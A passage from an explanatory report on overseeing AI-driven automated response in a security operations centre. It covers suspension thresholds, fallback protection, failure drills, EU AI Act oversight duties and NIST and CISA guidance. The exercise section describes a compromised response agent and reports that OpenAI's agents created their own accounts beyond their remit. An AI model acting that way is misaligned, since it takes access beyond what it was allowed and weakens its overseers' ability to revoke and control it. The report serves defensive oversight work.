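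CrowdStrike describes the pattern files as configuration data, not code. The Cloudflare outage 16 months later also began with a data file sent to a whole network at once. A SOC also changes thresholds, exceptions, protected lists and a language model's instructions without touching code. One such change can alter thousands of decisions, so a team should release these changes in stages too.

### Limits that suspend authority

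NIST's preliminary draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) advises organisations to define in advance what triggers the rollback of an AI component. CISA similarly recommends thresholds for returning to systems without AI. Neither document gives numbers, but the hypothetical company can derive some from its own costs.

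| What the company monitors | Expected | Limit | Automatic result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolations in an hour | 5 | 15 | A person approves any further isolation |
| Flags in a day | 116 | Above 176 | A person approves isolations |
| Flags in a day | 116 | Below 84 | An analyst checks for missing data |
| Share of isolations that analysts reverse in a week | 86% | 91% | A person approves isolations |
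| Serious wrongful actions | None | One | A person approves that type of action |
| Actions that repeat one an analyst has reversed | None | One | The software loses all power to act |
| Missing input that an action depends on | None | 10 minutes | A person approves that action |
| Disagreement with analysts who judged the case first | Rate from shadow mode | Double that rate, or a cluster on one account | A person approves actions on that type of alert |

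Isolating laptops is worthwhile only while there are fewer than ten false alarms for each real attack. With 16 real attacks a day, the limit is 160 false alarms, or 176 flags in total. This corresponds to a reversal rate of 91%, provided that the analysts' reversals are correct. The lower limit of 84 flags is below the average by about three times the normal daily variation. One serious mistake cancels almost a week's benefit, which justifies a pause to find the cause. The remaining limits are based on judgement.

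Limits that are too tight suspend a healthy system. If flags arrived independently and evenly through the day, chance alone would push the hourly count above 15 about once every two or three years. Real flags cluster in working hours, so the company should check the limit against its own records before using it.

The hourly count reacts to a faulty update almost at once, but investigations may take weeks to confirm that an action was wrongful. Evasion is harder to detect, because confirmed attacks also fall when attackers are less active. The team can tell the two apart with the simulated attacks it already runs to check recall.

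An intruder could use decoys to trigger a suspension, so the company should suspend only the affected action or type of alert where it can, and page an analyst each time. The limits should run under a separate account that the response software cannot change.

Only a person should restore the software's authority, and only after finding the cause. When OpenAI resumed its tests in July 2026, its agents were back on the internet by the next day. After a repair, the software should return to shadow mode or to the small group of machines, because its earlier clean record no longer applies.

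### What keeps running after a suspension

Basic protection should not depend on the model. Fixed rules can still block files and addresses the company already knows are malicious, and logins can still require a second factor. These protections should run all the time, so nobody has to switch them on during an emergency.

Megas and colleagues suggest automatic failover to a trusted earlier version of the model, but warn that earlier versions may have the same fault. Reverting helps after a bad update, but does little when attackers have found a new way to evade detection, because it would probably have fooled the earlier version too. If the models run on a vendor's servers, a lost connection can make them all unavailable at once. CISA advises buyers to ask whether a product works without continuous access to the vendor's cloud.

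Stopping the software may also leave laptops it has already isolated cut off indefinitely if the software itself tracks when each isolation expires. A separate program should track these times.

Analysts then take over the work. In one shift, two analysts can review about 51 of the day's 116 flags. If they start with the 76 flags with strong evidence, they will reach about 10 of the day's 16 real attacks. A company that finds this unacceptable needs more staff on call, or a fixed rule that isolates laptops on a few unmistakable signals.

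### Exercises with failing tools

Staff should practise with tools that have been made to fail, in an exercise run by a colleague who knows the plan and can stop it. To simulate false alarms, the colleague makes 20 test laptops look infected. The software should stop after isolating 15, and staff then have to find the false signal and release the laptops. The colleague times both steps and checks that the laptops were properly released.

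To simulate a slow tool, the colleague delays the model's answers by 20 minutes and later cuts them off. The delay can be harder to notice than the cutoff because the dashboard still shows activity. Staff then have to investigate and isolate a laptop by hand. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode the manual skills needed when it fails. The agency recommends training plant operators to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. An analyst could similarly phone the laptop's owner or read the network equipment's own log.

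In an exercise that simulates a compromised tool, a red team receives the response software's credentials. Staff have to revoke the software's privileges without using its console and discuss the problem on a channel it cannot read. Changing one password may not be enough, since a compromised agent may have created its own accounts, as OpenAI's agents did. Megas and colleagues list quickly removing a compromised agent's privileges as a containment step, and they advise keeping records of its inputs, outputs and chains of decisions. Staff can distinguish the software's actions from people's only if it has its own identity in the logs, which CISA also recommends. The logs need to be stored where the software cannot alter them.

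Staff should also rehearse a failure like CrowdStrike's, in which the security tool disables the machine it runs on. A reversal script may never reach a laptop that keeps restarting, so staff should repair one by hand and time the work. Repairing 1,000 laptops at 15 minutes each would take 250 hours of staff time.

### Binding duties under the EU AI Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is the main binding text on these subjects, but its requirements for human oversight and robustness apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk.

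Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behaviour, stay aware of automation bias, override or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. It would be hard to call the state safe if a stop button left a thousand laptops isolated with no way to release them.

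Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Providers must state the accuracy figures in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, protect the system against attacks such as poisoning and evasion. Neither article sets a maximum rate of wrongful actions, so a company has to set its own.

Most automated response in an ordinary SOC probably falls outside these duties. The high-risk list includes safety components of critical infrastructure, such as the supply of water or electricity, but under recital 55 of the Act, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. Recitals guide the interpretation of the law but do not create duties. A system that detects intruders and also shuts down pumps to protect people would be harder to describe as solely for cybersecurity. A product that scores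 employees' behaviour for their managers could also be high-risk, under the list's employment heading.

Even for high-risk systems, the duties do not apply yet. An amendment, the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in employment and critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, an online copy of *Article 14* gives the date as 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley notes that the amendment also clarified the Act's scope, so a company unsure whether the Act covers it should check the current text.

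### Official advice

The two government documents cited above on monitoring and fallback are advisory. CISA's guidance states that all actions under it are voluntary and that it does not override existing legal obligations. For industrial systems, where isolating a controller could stop a physical process, it recommends limiting AI's active control unless a person is in the loop, and says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions."

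The NIST draft is more favourable to automation, partly because it covers cybersecurity in general. Its examples of useful AI include automated lockdown and teams of agents that check each other's work, although it also calls for human review.

The draft is also unfinished. The comment period closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held further working sessions in April and May. In late 2026 NIST's project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), still listed the comments as under review and offered only the preliminary draft.

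A buyer can make some of this advice binding by writing it into a contract. CISA suggests terms that require the vendor to explain a product's AI features and let the operator switch them off. It also wants vendors to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A SOC could also require the vendor to release updates in stages and let the customer delay them, as CrowdStrike now does.
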